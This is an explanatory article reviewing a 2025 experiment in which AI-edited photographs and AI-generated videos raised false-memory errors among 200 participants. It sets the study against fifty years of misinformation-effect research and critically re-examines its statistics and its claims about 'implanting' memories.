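# Synthetic Human Memories: the experiment on AI-edited images, AI-generated videos and false memories

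## What is a false memory, and how can a picture cause one?

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found, in an experiment with 200 people, that AI-altered versions of photographs led people to misremember originals they had seen minutes earlier. Those who watched AI-generated videos of the altered pictures made about twice as many errors as those who saw the originals again, and they were more confident in their errors. Some of the attention the paper received went to its co-author Elizabeth Loftus of the University of California, Irvine, who has spent some fifty years showing how easily people come to remember things that never happened. Some went to the finding, highlighted in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*, that the manipulation works even on people who know that AI made what they are looking at.

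A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen or that differs from what happened. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) retells the story of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who vividly recalled an attempted kidnapping in his infancy. Years later he learned that his nanny had invented it, but he could still "remember" it. Someone who looks at a wedding photograph and later wrongly remembers the bride smiling also has a false memory under this definition. The 2025 experiment tested only small details like the bride's smile, and the researchers counted any wrong answer about an original photograph as a false memory.

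*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of experiments published between 1975 and 2025, defines the misinformation effect as the drop in accuracy about an event after a person encounters misleading information about it. *The misinformation effect*, by Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, defines it as the tendency of misleading information to alter the memory of an event. The two definitions differ because a test score measures accuracy, and it takes further argument to conclude that the memory itself changed.

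Source misattribution means remembering a detail correctly but assigning it to the wrong source. For example, someone may remember the smiling bride from the edited picture but believe that she was in the original.

### The stop sign and the yield sign

In experiments on the misinformation effect, people usually see an event, are given misleading information about it, and then take a test on the event. The classic version comes from Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*.

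In their first experiment, 195 students watched 30 colour slides, about three seconds each, in which a red Datsun drives up to an intersection, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Roughly half the students saw a stop sign at the intersection and the rest saw a yield sign. Everyone then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign. For 100 of the students, this question named the wrong sign. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students saw pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had been misled. Guessing would give 50%, so the misled students leaned towards the wrong sign rather than merely forgetting the right one.

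The gap between 75% and 41% slightly overstates the effect, because the better group had been reminded of the right answer. A later experiment in the same paper gives a fairer estimate of what one misleading phrase can do, because its comparison group got no reminder. Eighty people saw a different accident, with details such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree, and then read a description that sometimes mentioned a shovel there instead. They chose the right slide 70.8% of the time when the description left the detail out and 55.3% when it got the detail wrong, a difference of about 15 points.

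Loftus and colleagues guessed that the shovel misled people less than the traffic sign because shovels vary more in appearance. A person who reads the word "shovel" imagines a particular shovel, and may reject the test slide because the shovel in it looks different. Stop signs all look alike, so the imagined one matches the slide. By the same reasoning, an edited photograph should be a potent form of misinformation, because it shows the exact false detail and the viewer doesn't have to imagine it.

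The timing of the misleading question also mattered. Among 648 students, those who were asked it right after the slides identified the correct sign 46% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those asked just before the test. The 2025 experiment also showed its altered pictures just before its memory test.

To check whether the students were just going along with the questionnaire, the 1978 team told 90 people after the test that the questionnaire might have mentioned a different sign from the one on the slide, and asked them to report both. Of the 17 misled people who had picked the wrong sign, only 12% gave a fully correct account. The group is tiny, but the result is evidence that they weren't just going along with it. In another check, 90 people tried to fill in a diagram of the scene, and 45% drew or named the correct sign. Some of the others may have noticed the sign without drawing it,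 but if anyone never took it in, the misleading question could only fill a gap, because they had no memory of the sign to overwrite.

Even when people did take in the new information, it might have altered the old memory, or both might have remained in memory, with people recalling the new information instead. Loftus and colleagues wrote that they could not tell from their data which explanation was right, and the mechanism is still in dispute. The effect itself has been replicated. Wiechert's team reran the timing experiment online, with a car accident filmed inside the video game Grand Theft Auto and misleading statements from supposed fellow witnesses. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the result as a success, with misled participants reporting the correct sign less often than controls.

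### From a detail to a whole event

Planting a memory of an entire event takes far more work than changing a detail of something people really saw, such as by swapping one road sign for another.

Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published the founding study, "lost in the mall", in 1995. They gave 24 people four stories about their childhoods, based on information from an older relative. Three were true, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was made up. After a written booklet and two interviews, six of the 24 (25%) reported remembering at least part of the made-up story. In *Lost in the mall again* (2023), Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland. The share who reported a false memory rose from 15% in the booklet to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second.

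The 35% figure comes from the researchers' own coding of what participants said, and 33 of the 43 cases were "partial" memories. When the interviewers asked participants directly whether they remembered getting lost, only 14% said yes. Another 52% did not remember it but believed it had happened. It is therefore easy to make people believe in a false event, but much less common for them to feel that they remember it.

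Critics have made this point for years. *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) raises the questions of whether participants would agree that they had an actual memory and whether some of what they recalled might be true. On the second question, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, cite other memory researchers' reasonable reply that people build all their memories partly from real fragments, so a false memory that contains true pieces is still false. This reply does not narrow the gap between 35% and 14%.

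In 2002, Kimberley Wade and colleagues in New Zealand and Canada introduced pictures to this line of research by pasting childhood photographs of 20 adults into a picture of a hot-air balloon. None of the 20 had ever taken such a ride. They looked at the fake alongside three real childhood photographs in three interviews over one to two weeks. When people couldn't remember the ride, the interviewer asked them to close their eyes, imagine being in the basket, and think about the weather and the view. They also took the pictures home to concentrate on each night. Seven people reported at least a partial memory of the ride by the end of the first interview. By the end of the third, ten did, four with clear memories and six with partial ones.

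Later papers quote this result as "about half". But those ten people's average confidence that the ride had really happened was only 44.5%. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw the photograph without doing the imagery exercises, so we can't tell how much the photograph contributed on its own.

### Doctored photographs and videos before generative AI

In *Changing History*, Agnoli (2007) describes an experiment conducted with Dario Sacchi and Loftus in which no interviewer coaxed the participants. Italian participants saw either original or doctored photographs of two protests, one in Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989 and one in Rome in 2003 against the war in Iraq. UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) gives the number of participants as 299. People who saw the doctored Beijing picture estimated a larger crowd. Those who saw the doctored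 Rome picture rated the protest as more violent and more negative, recalled more injuries and property damage, and were less inclined to join future protests.

It is unclear how much of this is memory, because the experimenters had not shown anyone the original event, which is the first of the three steps. Someone who knows little about Beijing in 1989 can estimate the crowd size from the photograph, which would be an inference about the past rather than a recollection. Later work on public events found weaker effects. In *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs*, pictures that added protesters and unrest to the 2012 Olympic torch relay or the 2011 royal wedding had small effects on some beliefs, even when a disclaimer or clumsy editing made it obvious that they were fake.

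The evidence that doctored video can distort memory is stronger. In *Digitally manipulating memory*, Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009) had people watch and copy simple actions, then showed them doctored footage suggesting that they had performed extra ones. The researchers also asked participants to imagine performing some actions. Two weeks later, either the footage or the imagining alone was often enough to distort both belief and memory, and the two together had a larger effect.

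*Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, by Nash, Wade and Brewer, describes a companion experiment from the same period that tried to answer that question. Each of 60 participants sat across from a research assistant and copied 26 actions on camera. After the participant left, the assistant filmed herself doing two more, such as saluting or clapping. For a third of the participants, the researchers made a split-screen clip that showed the new footage beside a shot of the participant watching. Since participants had copied every action they watched, the clip implied that they had done the new ones too. Another third saw the same clips with their own half of the screen masked, and the rest saw a stranger do the actions in a different room. Two days after the filming, everyone watched their clips and then rated, from 1 to 8, how well they remembered performing each action.

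All three versions, including the one showing a stranger, raised memory ratings for actions the participants had never performed. The researchers attribute this to familiarity, because people judge where a mental image came from partly by how easily it comes to mind, and a recently watched clip makes the image come easily. The version that showed participants themselves had a much larger effect than the other two. The likely cause is credibility, because people who take footage as proof that something happened will accept a fainter image as a memory. The version showing the right room and the right assistant had no measurably larger effect than the one showing a stranger.

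Clark and colleagues used the same trick on 20 people and then told them which clips were fake. Belief in the fake actions fell to the level of actions nobody had suggested. Memory ratings also fell, but stayed higher than those for the unsuggested actions, so some false recollection remained after the correction.

One doctored-video experiment, reported by Medical Xpress (2009), measured what people would testify to rather than what they remembered. Participants completed a gambling task, and some later saw fake footage of the person beside them failing to return money to the bank. Nearly 40% of those shown the footage signed a statement that they had witnessed the cheating, and another 10% signed when asked again. Only 10% signed among people who were told the footage existed but didn't see it, and about 5% among those told only that their neighbour was under suspicion. Those who signed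 after seeing the footage may have trusted it over their own recollection.

Given these earlier studies, one sentence in the preprint of the 2025 paper is hard to defend. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) wrote that they believed theirs to be "the first study to examine the impact of manipulated videos" on false memories. The doctored-video experiments of 2009 came fifteen years earlier. The preprint's introduction also cites previous work on false memories from deepfakes, AI-made audio or video in which a person says or does something they never said or did. Loftus, a co-author of the preprint, also co-wrote the 2025 history of the field, which credits the 2009 studies with showing that doctored videos distort both belief and memory. The sentence does not appear in the abstract of either the preprint or the published paper. The preprint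 also makes a more modest claim, that it is one of the first studies of false memories from generative AI editing, which the older work does not contradict.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the need for human labor used to limit how widely altered images could be used to cause false memories. Researchers edited the images by hand, planned the interviews, won the participants' trust and guided them through the material. The split-screen clips of 2009 needed new filming and editing for every participant. Generative AI can automate both making altered pictures and showing them to people, and phone makers now build such editing tools into their products. Google's Best Take merges the best parts of several shots, Apple and Samsung offer edits in a few taps, and services such as OpenAI's Sora, Luma's Dream Machine and Kling turn a still photograph into a realistic video. Pataranutaporn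 and colleagues also suspect that people are less on guard against a slight change to a real picture than against an outright fabrication.

The argument is stronger for details than for whole events, because a phone can produce the balloon photograph but can't conduct the three interviews that went with it. In 1978, one sentence in a questionnaire was enough to create a false memory of a detail. The preprint's most worrying example also involves a detail. A camera filter removes a bystander as clutter and keeps no original. The photograph later turns out to show a crime scene, and its owner testifies from the edited version.

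## What did the experiment do, and what did it find?

The experiment followed the same three steps as the 1978 traffic-sign study. Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran it online with 200 adults living in the United States, half women and half men. The participants were 20 to 73 years old, with an average age of 38, and came through CloudResearch, a service that supplies volunteers for online studies.

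The detailed figures come from the September 2024 preprint. The final paper was published in April 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. In its abstract, Pataranutaporn and colleagues report the same sample size and the same main ratios for the group that saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited images. That group had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group and 1.19 times as much confidence in them.

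### The procedure

Participants did not know they were about to take a memory test. The consent form mentioned possible deception, and the introduction told them they would see some images, then "filtered" versions of them, and then give feedback on the filter. After an attention check, they had two minutes to flip through 24 photographs, much as they would on Instagram, which allowed an average of five seconds each. They couldn't go back once they had finished. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes.

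Next, all four groups saw a second set of 24 pictures or clips, labelled as AI-enhanced. The control group's "enhanced" pictures were the same photographs as before. Nobody learned what the edits were. After another attention check, participants answered 24 questions about the originals, one for each photograph. Each question came with a copy of the photograph with the key detail masked, so people knew which picture it concerned without seeing the answer. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and rated their confidence from 1 (extremely lacking in confidence) to 7 (extremely confident).

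One edit, for example, added a military vehicle to a scene. Everyone first saw the scene without the vehicle. A few minutes later, the control group saw the same image again, while the edited-image group saw the version with the vehicle. The researchers asked, "Did you remember seeing a military vehicle in the picture?" The correct answer was "disagree", and they counted "agree" as a false memory. They asked in the same way whether participants remembered the bride smiling in the wedding photograph.

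Other edits removed something. In one case the researchers removed military uniforms, then asked participants whether they remembered a man wearing one. A person who relied on the edited picture would wrongly disagree. Using both kinds of question helps account for people who tend to agree with anything.

### The pictures and the four groups

The experiment independently varied whether the second set contained edits and whether it consisted of stills or videos. The control group saw the original photographs again. The edited-image group saw AI-edited stills, the video-of-original group saw AI-generated videos made from the unedited photographs, and the video-of-edit group saw AI-generated videos made from the edited ones. This two-by-two design separates the effect of a false detail from the effect of animating the picture.

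The researchers edited the images with the AI tools in Adobe Photoshop. They used Luma's Dream Machine to turn each still into a five-second video. For most images, the software generated the motion without written instructions, but the researchers added instructions for a few that it animated badly.

The researchers edited only 12 of the 24 photographs. They left the other 12 unaltered to check whether the groups would remember those equally well, and the groups did. The main results therefore concern only the 12 edited items, four each from daily life, the news, and documentary or archive material. The edits included changing a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity and the time of day, removing signs of melting ice, and adding a stop sign. The researchers avoided edits that might damage someone's reputation, and chose politicians from countries with little influence on American politics.

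### Wrong answers

| Group | Wrong answers (SD) | Wrong items out of 12 | Correct answers | Unsure | Confidence in wrong answers (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 18.9% (14.2) | 2.27 | 66.2% | 15.0% | 4.54 (2.04) |
| Video-of-original | 23.7% (18.1) | 2.84 | 58.2% | 18.2% | 4.38 (2.22) |
| Edited-image | 31.4% (16.0) | 3.76 | 53.9% | 14.7% | 5.03 (1.09) |
| Video-of-edit | 38.7% (18.8) | 4.64 | 43.8% | 17.5% | 5.41 (1.45) |

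SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differed from each other. The "unsure" figures are what remains after subtracting the wrong and correct answers from the total. The preprint lists 50 people in each group, but the item counts imply group sizes of 49, 50, 51 and 50, in the order of the table.

People in the control group got more than two of the 12 items wrong on average, even though they saw the same photographs twice. "Twice as many" false memories therefore means about 2.4 more wrong answers per person than in the control group. MIT Media Lab describes the increase as "up to 2 times". The "up to" is needed because the ratio was about 1.7 for people who saw edited stills.

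The scores did not follow a bell curve, so the researchers used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks instead of raw scores. The P-value was about 0.0000002, meaning that if the groups did not differ, chance would produce differences this large about twice in ten million experiments. When the researchers compared pairs of groups, the control group differed clearly from the edited-image group (P = 0.00025) and even more clearly from the video-of-edit group (P below 0.0000001). The two video groups differed from each other (P = 0.00006), so false details affected scores in videos as well as in stills.

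Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not report it, but calculated from their figures, it is about 0.8 for the edited-image group and about 1.2 for the video-of-edit group, each compared with the control group. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 or more a large effect. With a d of 1.2, if the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the video-of-edit group would make more errors than one from the control group about four times in five.

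### Did video amplify the effect?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that video "significantly amplifies" memory distortion. This could mean that video adds errors of its own, or that a false detail distorts memory more when it is shown moving. There is fairly good evidence for the first interpretation but almost none for the second.

If video made false details more potent, editing should cause a larger increase in wrong answers in videos than in stills. Editing raised the share of wrong answers by 12.5 percentage points in stills (from 18.9% to 31.4%) and by 15.0 points in videos (from 23.7% to 38.7%). These increases differ by only 2.5 points. Given the spread of the scores, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points either way, so the true difference could easily be zero. The effects of editing and video roughly add up. They also roughly multiply, since 1.66 times as many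 errors from editing and 1.25 times as many from video would together give 2.08 times as many, close to the observed 2.05. Neither calculation shows an extra effect from combining the two. A larger experiment might find one, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not test for it. They compared the four groups as separate conditions, which doesn't make use of the two-by-two design.

The most direct way to test whether video adds errors of its own is to compare the edited-image group with the video-of-edit group, since both saw the same false details. The preprint's pairwise results for wrong answers don't include this comparison, but it can be calculated from the others because they all use the same average ranks. The resulting P-value is about 0.08, so the difference between 31.4% and 38.7% is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

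Video had a clearer effect on other measures. The share of correct answers fell from 53.9% in the edited-image group to 43.8% in the video-of-edit group (P = 0.008), partly because more people were unsure. The researchers also calculated a score that combined accuracy with confidence. Each correct answer added its confidence rating to the score, each wrong answer subtracted it, and unsure answers counted as zero. With 12 items, the score could range from −84 to 84. The control group averaged 32.1, the video-of-original group 24.8, the edited-image group 15.8 and the video-of-edit group 3.0. In the video-of-edit group, wrong answers nearly cancelled out the correct ones. The difference between the edited-image and video-of-edit groups was significant (P = 0.03).

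Video raised the rate of wrong answers by about 6 points, averaged across edited and unedited pictures, and the figures in the table imply that chance is an unlikely explanation (P of about 0.01). Editing had more than twice as large an effect. The group that saw videos of the original pictures made 4.8 points more errors than the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Video of an unedited picture might still cause errors, because the software has to invent whatever the still doesn't show, such as how a face moves.

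### Confidence in the wrong answers

The finding about confidence is weaker than the finding about errors. Average confidence in wrong answers, on the seven-point scale, was 4.54 in the control group and 5.41 in the video-of-edit group. This is the reported 1.19-fold increase, a medium effect (Cohen's d of about 0.5). The edited-image group averaged 5.03, but the researchers do not list its difference from the control group as significant, so there is no good evidence that edited images alone made people more confident in their errors.

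Even the result for video depends on how one handles multiple comparisons. Four groups make six pairs, and running six tests makes a low P-value more likely to occur by chance, so researchers usually correct for this. In their methods, Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P-value by the number of tests. But in their results, they name a more lenient method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

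The pairwise P-values they list appear to have had neither correction. For wrong answers, correct answers and confidence, the overall Kruskal-Wallis statistic rebuilt from these values matches the published one only if the values are raw. This hardly matters for wrong answers, where the P-values are so small that multiplying them by six changes nothing important. It matters much more for confidence, where the raw P-value for video-of-edit against control is 0.014. The lenient correction raises it to about 0.045, just under the threshold, and Bonferroni raises it to 0.08.

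A possibly more serious problem is that the researchers do not explain how they handled people who got none of the 12 items wrong, and so had no confidence in wrong answers to average. Judging by the control group's average and spread, roughly one in seven of its members probably made no errors, compared with about one in fifty in the video-of-edit group. Yet the published statistics fit groups of about 50, which suggests that nobody was left out of the calculation. If the researchers entered these people as zeros, the zeros would have lowered the control group's average much more than the video-of-edit group's.

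That would also explain why the standard deviations for confidence are larger in the two groups that saw no edits (2.04 and 2.22) than in the other two (1.09 and 1.45). Without the zeros, the control group's average would be around 5.3 and the gap would shrink from 0.9 points to perhaps 0.3. This is a guess that would need to be checked against the data. The comparison between the edited-image and video-of-edit groups is less affected by this problem, because few people in either would have had a perfect score. The raw P-value for that comparison is 0.024, so video may have raised confidence a little.

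The preprint has other errors that do not affect the results. It gives a P-value of 8.246 for the unsure answers, which is impossible and should evidently read 0.8246. It marks the overall confidence result as "P>0.05" beside the correct value of 0.0354. It also treats a low P-value on a test of normality as evidence that the combined scores followed a bell curve, when it indicates that they did not.

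### Edits to people, objects and surroundings

The edits increased wrong answers for all three kinds of subject matter: daily life, news and documentary pictures. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also sorted the edits by what they changed, and reported these percentages of wrong answers:

| What the edit changed | Control | Video-of-original | Edited-image | Video-of-edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
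| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Environment | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |

The researchers conclude that changes to the environment, such as the time of day, increased false memories the most, to 2.2 times the control group's rate, though their own percentages give a ratio of 3.5. The ratio is high mainly because the control group made so few errors about the environment. In percentage points, edits to people had the largest effect, a rise of 26 points compared with 24 for the environment and 21 for objects. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' suggestion that details about people are "less susceptible to additional distortion".

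Video also seems to have increased errors much more for objects than for people. Edited stills raised errors about objects by only 5 points, and turning those stills into video added another 16. For people, the stills added 23 points and video less than 4. This is too little evidence to support a theory, because each category apparently contains only three photographs, and one unusual picture could produce the whole pattern.

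The preprint describes nine specific edits, three in each of three categories, but there were twelve photographs. Subtracting the errors on these nine from the totals gives the results for the other three. The control group got those three wrong 31% of the time and the video-of-edit group 39%, a much smaller difference than for the nine, where the rates were 15% and 38%. Some edits therefore misled people far more than others, and "twice as many" is an average over pictures with quite different results.

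### Age, scepticism and familiarity with AI

The researchers also looked for traits that predicted how many false memories a person had. Of the eight terms in their statistical model, only age was significant (P = 0.01), with younger people making more errors. Each additional year of age went with 0.031 fewer wrong answers, which they call a small effect. An age difference of 40 years corresponds to about 1.2 wrong answers, not far below the 1.5 that edited stills added.

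This conflicts with earlier research. In their history of the misinformation effect, Loftus and colleagues report that older adults accept more misinformation than young adults. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that younger people may trust AI-altered pictures more because they see more of them. Another possible explanation is that the younger participants paid less attention. The model predicts the total number of errors and has no term for whether the edits affected younger people more, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

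The same limitation applies to the traits that made no significant difference, which included gender, education, self-rated memory, familiarity with AI filters and scepticism (P = 0.17). The researchers take the scepticism result as a sign that even people with a critical view of the media may be vulnerable. But they measured scepticism by asking whether the official media provides false information, whether government authorities deserve distrust and whether the World Health Organization hides its true interests. A person's answers to these questions may not reflect how sceptical they are of photographs.

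## Do the wrong answers mean that people's memories changed?

If someone wrongly said that the original photograph showed a military vehicle, the experiment recorded that answer and the person's confidence in it. Whether the person's memory had changed is a separate question. *The Fate of Memory* (Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar, 1985), which shares a co-author, Loftus, with the 2025 paper, used "memory" for the trace stored in the mind and "report" for what a person tells the experimenter. In those terms, the 2025 experiment measured reports.

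### Three routes to one wrong answer

Suppose that someone in the edited-image group agrees that the military vehicle was in the original.

The edit may have altered this person's memory. In that case, they first remembered the scene accurately, the second viewing added a vehicle to the memory, and they have lost the accurate version or can no longer recall it. Or they may remember the scene both with and without the vehicle but have mixed up which version came first, which is source misattribution. Or they may never have had a memory to alter, because they were looking at something else during the first viewing and didn't register whether the scene contained any vehicles. They would then answer from the edited version because it is the only one they can recall in enough detail.

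In each case the person picks "agree", and nothing in the questionnaire separates the three.

Answering from the edited version would even have been sensible. Participants expected "filtered" pictures, and a filter normally changes colours and lighting, so someone who hadn't noticed the vehicles the first time could reasonably assume that a filter hadn't added one. Others may have taken the question about the military to mean the picture they had just seen, because it referred only to "the picture", while the question about the bride referred to "the original picture".

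The control group's results are consistent with this explanation. After seeing the true photographs twice, its members answered only 66% of the 12 main questions correctly. They didn't remember about a third of the details well enough to answer correctly, and presumably they would have missed more after one look. If people in the edited-image group filled such gaps with details from the edited pictures, that alone could account for their 31% of wrong answers.

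### The hammer, the screwdriver and the wrench

Psychologists have argued over the same problem since 1985, when Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza claimed that the misinformation effect gave no evidence of damage to the original memory. In their experiments, people saw slides of a maintenance man with a tool, such as a hammer, then read a text that called it a screwdriver. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) list the ways a witness could, on this view, end up saying "screwdriver". He may have missed the hammer and remember only the screwdriver from the text. He may remember both but trust the text more. Or he may remember neither and guess.

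An invented example shows how much these people can affect the results. Suppose 40% of people remember the hammer. In a control group that read only about "a tool", the other 60% guess between hammer and screwdriver, and half of them guess right, so 70% answer correctly. In the misled group, suppose half of those who don't remember the hammer remember reading "screwdriver" and choose it, while the rest guess. Then only 55% answer correctly, although nobody has lost a memory. Those figures are almost the same as the 70.8% and 55.3% that Loftus and her colleagues found in 1978 with the skis and the shovel.

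McCloskey and Zaragoza solved this by leaving the misleading detail out of the options. Their modified test offered the hammer and a wrench, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the text. People who don't remember the hammer now have to guess between the two tools, even if they read about a screwdriver, so in the example both groups score 70%. If the text had damaged people's memory of the hammer, the misled group would still do worse. In six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between the groups.

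Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar replied that the test wasn't sensitive enough, because people with no memory of the hammer still pick it half the time. They cited a thesis by William Benzing, who repeated the procedure but let people spread points over several options according to how sure they were. Misled people did worse even on the modified version, though the gap was much smaller than on the usual test. Loftus and colleagues conceded that a substantial part of the misinformation effect may come from people who never stored the original detail.

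Their other objection was that a memory can be a blend. In an earlier experiment by Loftus, people saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. Asked to find the car's colour on a wheel of 30 shades, some picked a bluish green. A test that offers only the true answer and an unrelated one gives people no way to report a blend. McCloskey and Zaragoza could answer that people who remember both colours might deliberately choose a shade in between. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people were so sure of their blended answers, but they admitted they couldn't rule out that the original memory survived intact but inaccessible.

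*Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) combined 44 comparisons from experiments that used the modified test. Misled people chose the original detail 71.7% of the time, against 75.8% for people who hadn't been misled. Only 14 of the 44 differences were significant individually, but together they are strong evidence that misinformation does some damage to memory, or at least to people's access to it. Since guessing hides about half of any loss, the real damage may be nearer 8 percentage points than 4. But Payne and colleagues note that researchers may not have published results in the opposite direction, which would inflate the average difference.

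Across the listed results, the gap was larger after a delay, averaging 2.6 points when the test came in the same session and 7.4 points when it came at least a day later. The 2025 experiment tested people in the same session.

*Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (Belli, Lindsay and colleagues, 1994) provides better evidence of damage within minutes. In its first experiment, 72 students saw slides for five seconds each, read a partly false account and took a test 12 minutes after the slides ended. The experimenters warned them that the account contained errors and asked them to write down both versions of a detail if they remembered both, so they had little reason to give only the false version when they also remembered the true one. They still recalled the original detail less often when the account had contradicted it (36.8% of the time)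 than when it hadn't (47.2%).

Guessing could also explain about half of this gap. The researchers gave the test to 36 people who had never seen the details, and their guesses alone would have given the control condition a 5-point advantage. But the gap was still 12.5 points for the eight details where guessing gave no advantage. Some people also claimed to have seen things they had only read about. Belli and colleagues conclude from this experiment and three others that memory impairment and source misattribution both happen at short delays.

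So all three explanations probably describe some of the people in the 2025 experiment, and a modified test would have helped to show how many. The test would offer the original runner and a third version that nobody had seen, in place of the runner whose ethnicity the researchers changed. Judging by the earlier experiments, the difference between groups would probably shrink to a few points, though a photograph may harm memory more than a sentence does. The test would work less well for the added vehicle, because the original image had no vehicle to choose. Time of day varies continuously, like the colour of the car, so a row of pictures from noon to night could reveal memories that blend the original and edited images.

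Asking more than one question per photograph would be even simpler. In *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, Tversky and Tuchin (1989) replaced McCloskey and Zaragoza's forced choice with yes-or-no questions, which are similar to the "agree" and "disagree" options in the 2025 experiment. An experimenter can then ask about the hammer, the screwdriver and the wrench separately, and someone who remembers two tools can say yes to both. Participants in the 2025 experiment got only one question about each photograph, so they could not say that they remembered two versions.

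### No group saw the photographs only once

Even with a modified test, the comparison between groups would have had another problem. The control group saw the true photographs twice, while the groups whose pictures had been edited saw the true version once and a false version once. The difference between their results therefore combines the harm done by the edits with the help the control group got from a second look.

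To separate the two, the experiment needed a fifth group that saw the photographs once and then took the test. Without that group, the error rate after a single viewing is unknown. The table shows how the results would divide under three assumed rates, using the actual figures of 18.9% for the control group, 31.4% for the edited-image group and 38.7% for the video-of-edit group.

| Assumed errors after one viewing | Reduction from seeing the truth again | Increase from edited stills | Increase from videos of edits |
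|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0 points | 12 points | 20 points |
| 25% | 6 points | 6 points | 14 points |
| 31% | 12 points | 0 points | 8 points |

If the rate is 25%, half of the apparent effect of edited stills is the benefit of repetition, and the video-of-edit group made about 1.5 times as many errors as it would have without a second viewing, instead of twice as many. The bottom row probably understates the effect, because people who see a picture once and miss a detail can say they are unsure instead of answering wrongly. But a second look at a photograph surely helps somewhat, so the top row is also unlikely.

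The same weakness affects a 2026 experiment on AI-written summaries of an animated car accident, described in IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026). The 84% accuracy used for comparison comes from people whose summary had repeated the right answer.

### The study's evidence in its own favour

Pataranutaporn and colleagues have three results that narrow the possibilities.

The groups did about equally well on the 12 photographs that nobody edited (P = 0.72 for wrong answers). This makes it unlikely that the video-of-edit group happened to contain people with worse memories, or that a confusing second set made them careless about everything. The researchers report only test statistics for these items, not error rates, so they may have missed a modest difference. The result also fits all three explanations of the wrong answers, because people who answer from the last version they saw will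 do well when that version was accurate, as it was for these 12 pictures. And since every group saw these scenes twice, the results don't show how often people answer wrongly after a single viewing, which the study still lacks.

The share of "unsure" answers also stayed about the same, between 15% and 18% in all four groups. If the edits had only blurred people's memories, or if people had noticed two conflicting versions and been unable to choose, "unsure" should have become more common. Instead, wrong answers replaced correct ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that people lost correct memories, because some of the control group's correct answers may have come from its second look. People who never stored a detail would also show this pattern, since every group could answer from the second viewing.

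The higher confidence of the video-of-edit group counts against the idea that people were guessing or just trying to please the researchers. Someone who picks an answer at random has little reason to rate their confidence in it above 5 out of 7. Participants also expected to give feedback on a filter, so there was no obvious memory result for them to try to produce. But a person who clearly remembers a video of a military vehicle can be very confident while being wrong about which version the vehicle came from, or without having stored anything about vehicles from the original. The confidence result is also the least certain of the three, because of the doubts about multiple comparisons and about people who had no wrong answers to rate.

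Together, these results make a good case that the false details caused many of the errors, but they do not show that those details replaced existing memories. The difference matters for prevention, even if it may not seem to matter in court, where a witness who sincerely gives the wrong answer does the same damage either way. If most errors come from details people never stored, those who paid attention the first time are fairly safe, and a witness could learn to say "I didn't notice". If edits overwrite good memories, paying attention protects people much less.

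### Is "implant" the right word?

The paper's title states that AI-edited images and videos "can implant false memories". Memory researchers often use "implant" for memories of entire events, such as getting lost in a shopping mall, and the evidence that those can be implanted has weakened. The preprint cites the 35% rate in the 2023 mall replication as support for the original finding. But according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, researchers who reexamined the data found that none of the participants had formed a fully false memory of the event. Many had described real events or expressed serious doubt about the fake details.

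"Implant" also suggests something that lasts. The 2025 experiment took place in a single session, and the researchers didn't test participants again later. The effect could fade as people forget the edited pictures, or grow as they forget where each version came from. The researchers also didn't reveal the edits and then retest participants, so it is unknown whether a correction would have worked. In the 2012 experiment with doctored clips, telling people which clips were fake reduced their false memories but didn't eliminate them.

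Participants saw each altered picture only once, and briefly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect repeated exposure to have a stronger effect, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The photographs showed strangers' weddings and distant news events. People have their own memories of their weddings and can check a picture against other photographs or ask other guests. That could make them harder to mislead, although they may trust their own albums more. The paper's most personal examples, such as a family photograph that a phone has quietly improved, therefore go well beyond what it tested.

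All the participants lived in the United States, and only 12 of the photographs were edited. Testing more people on the same 12 pictures would make the estimate for those pictures more precise but would reveal little about other edits.

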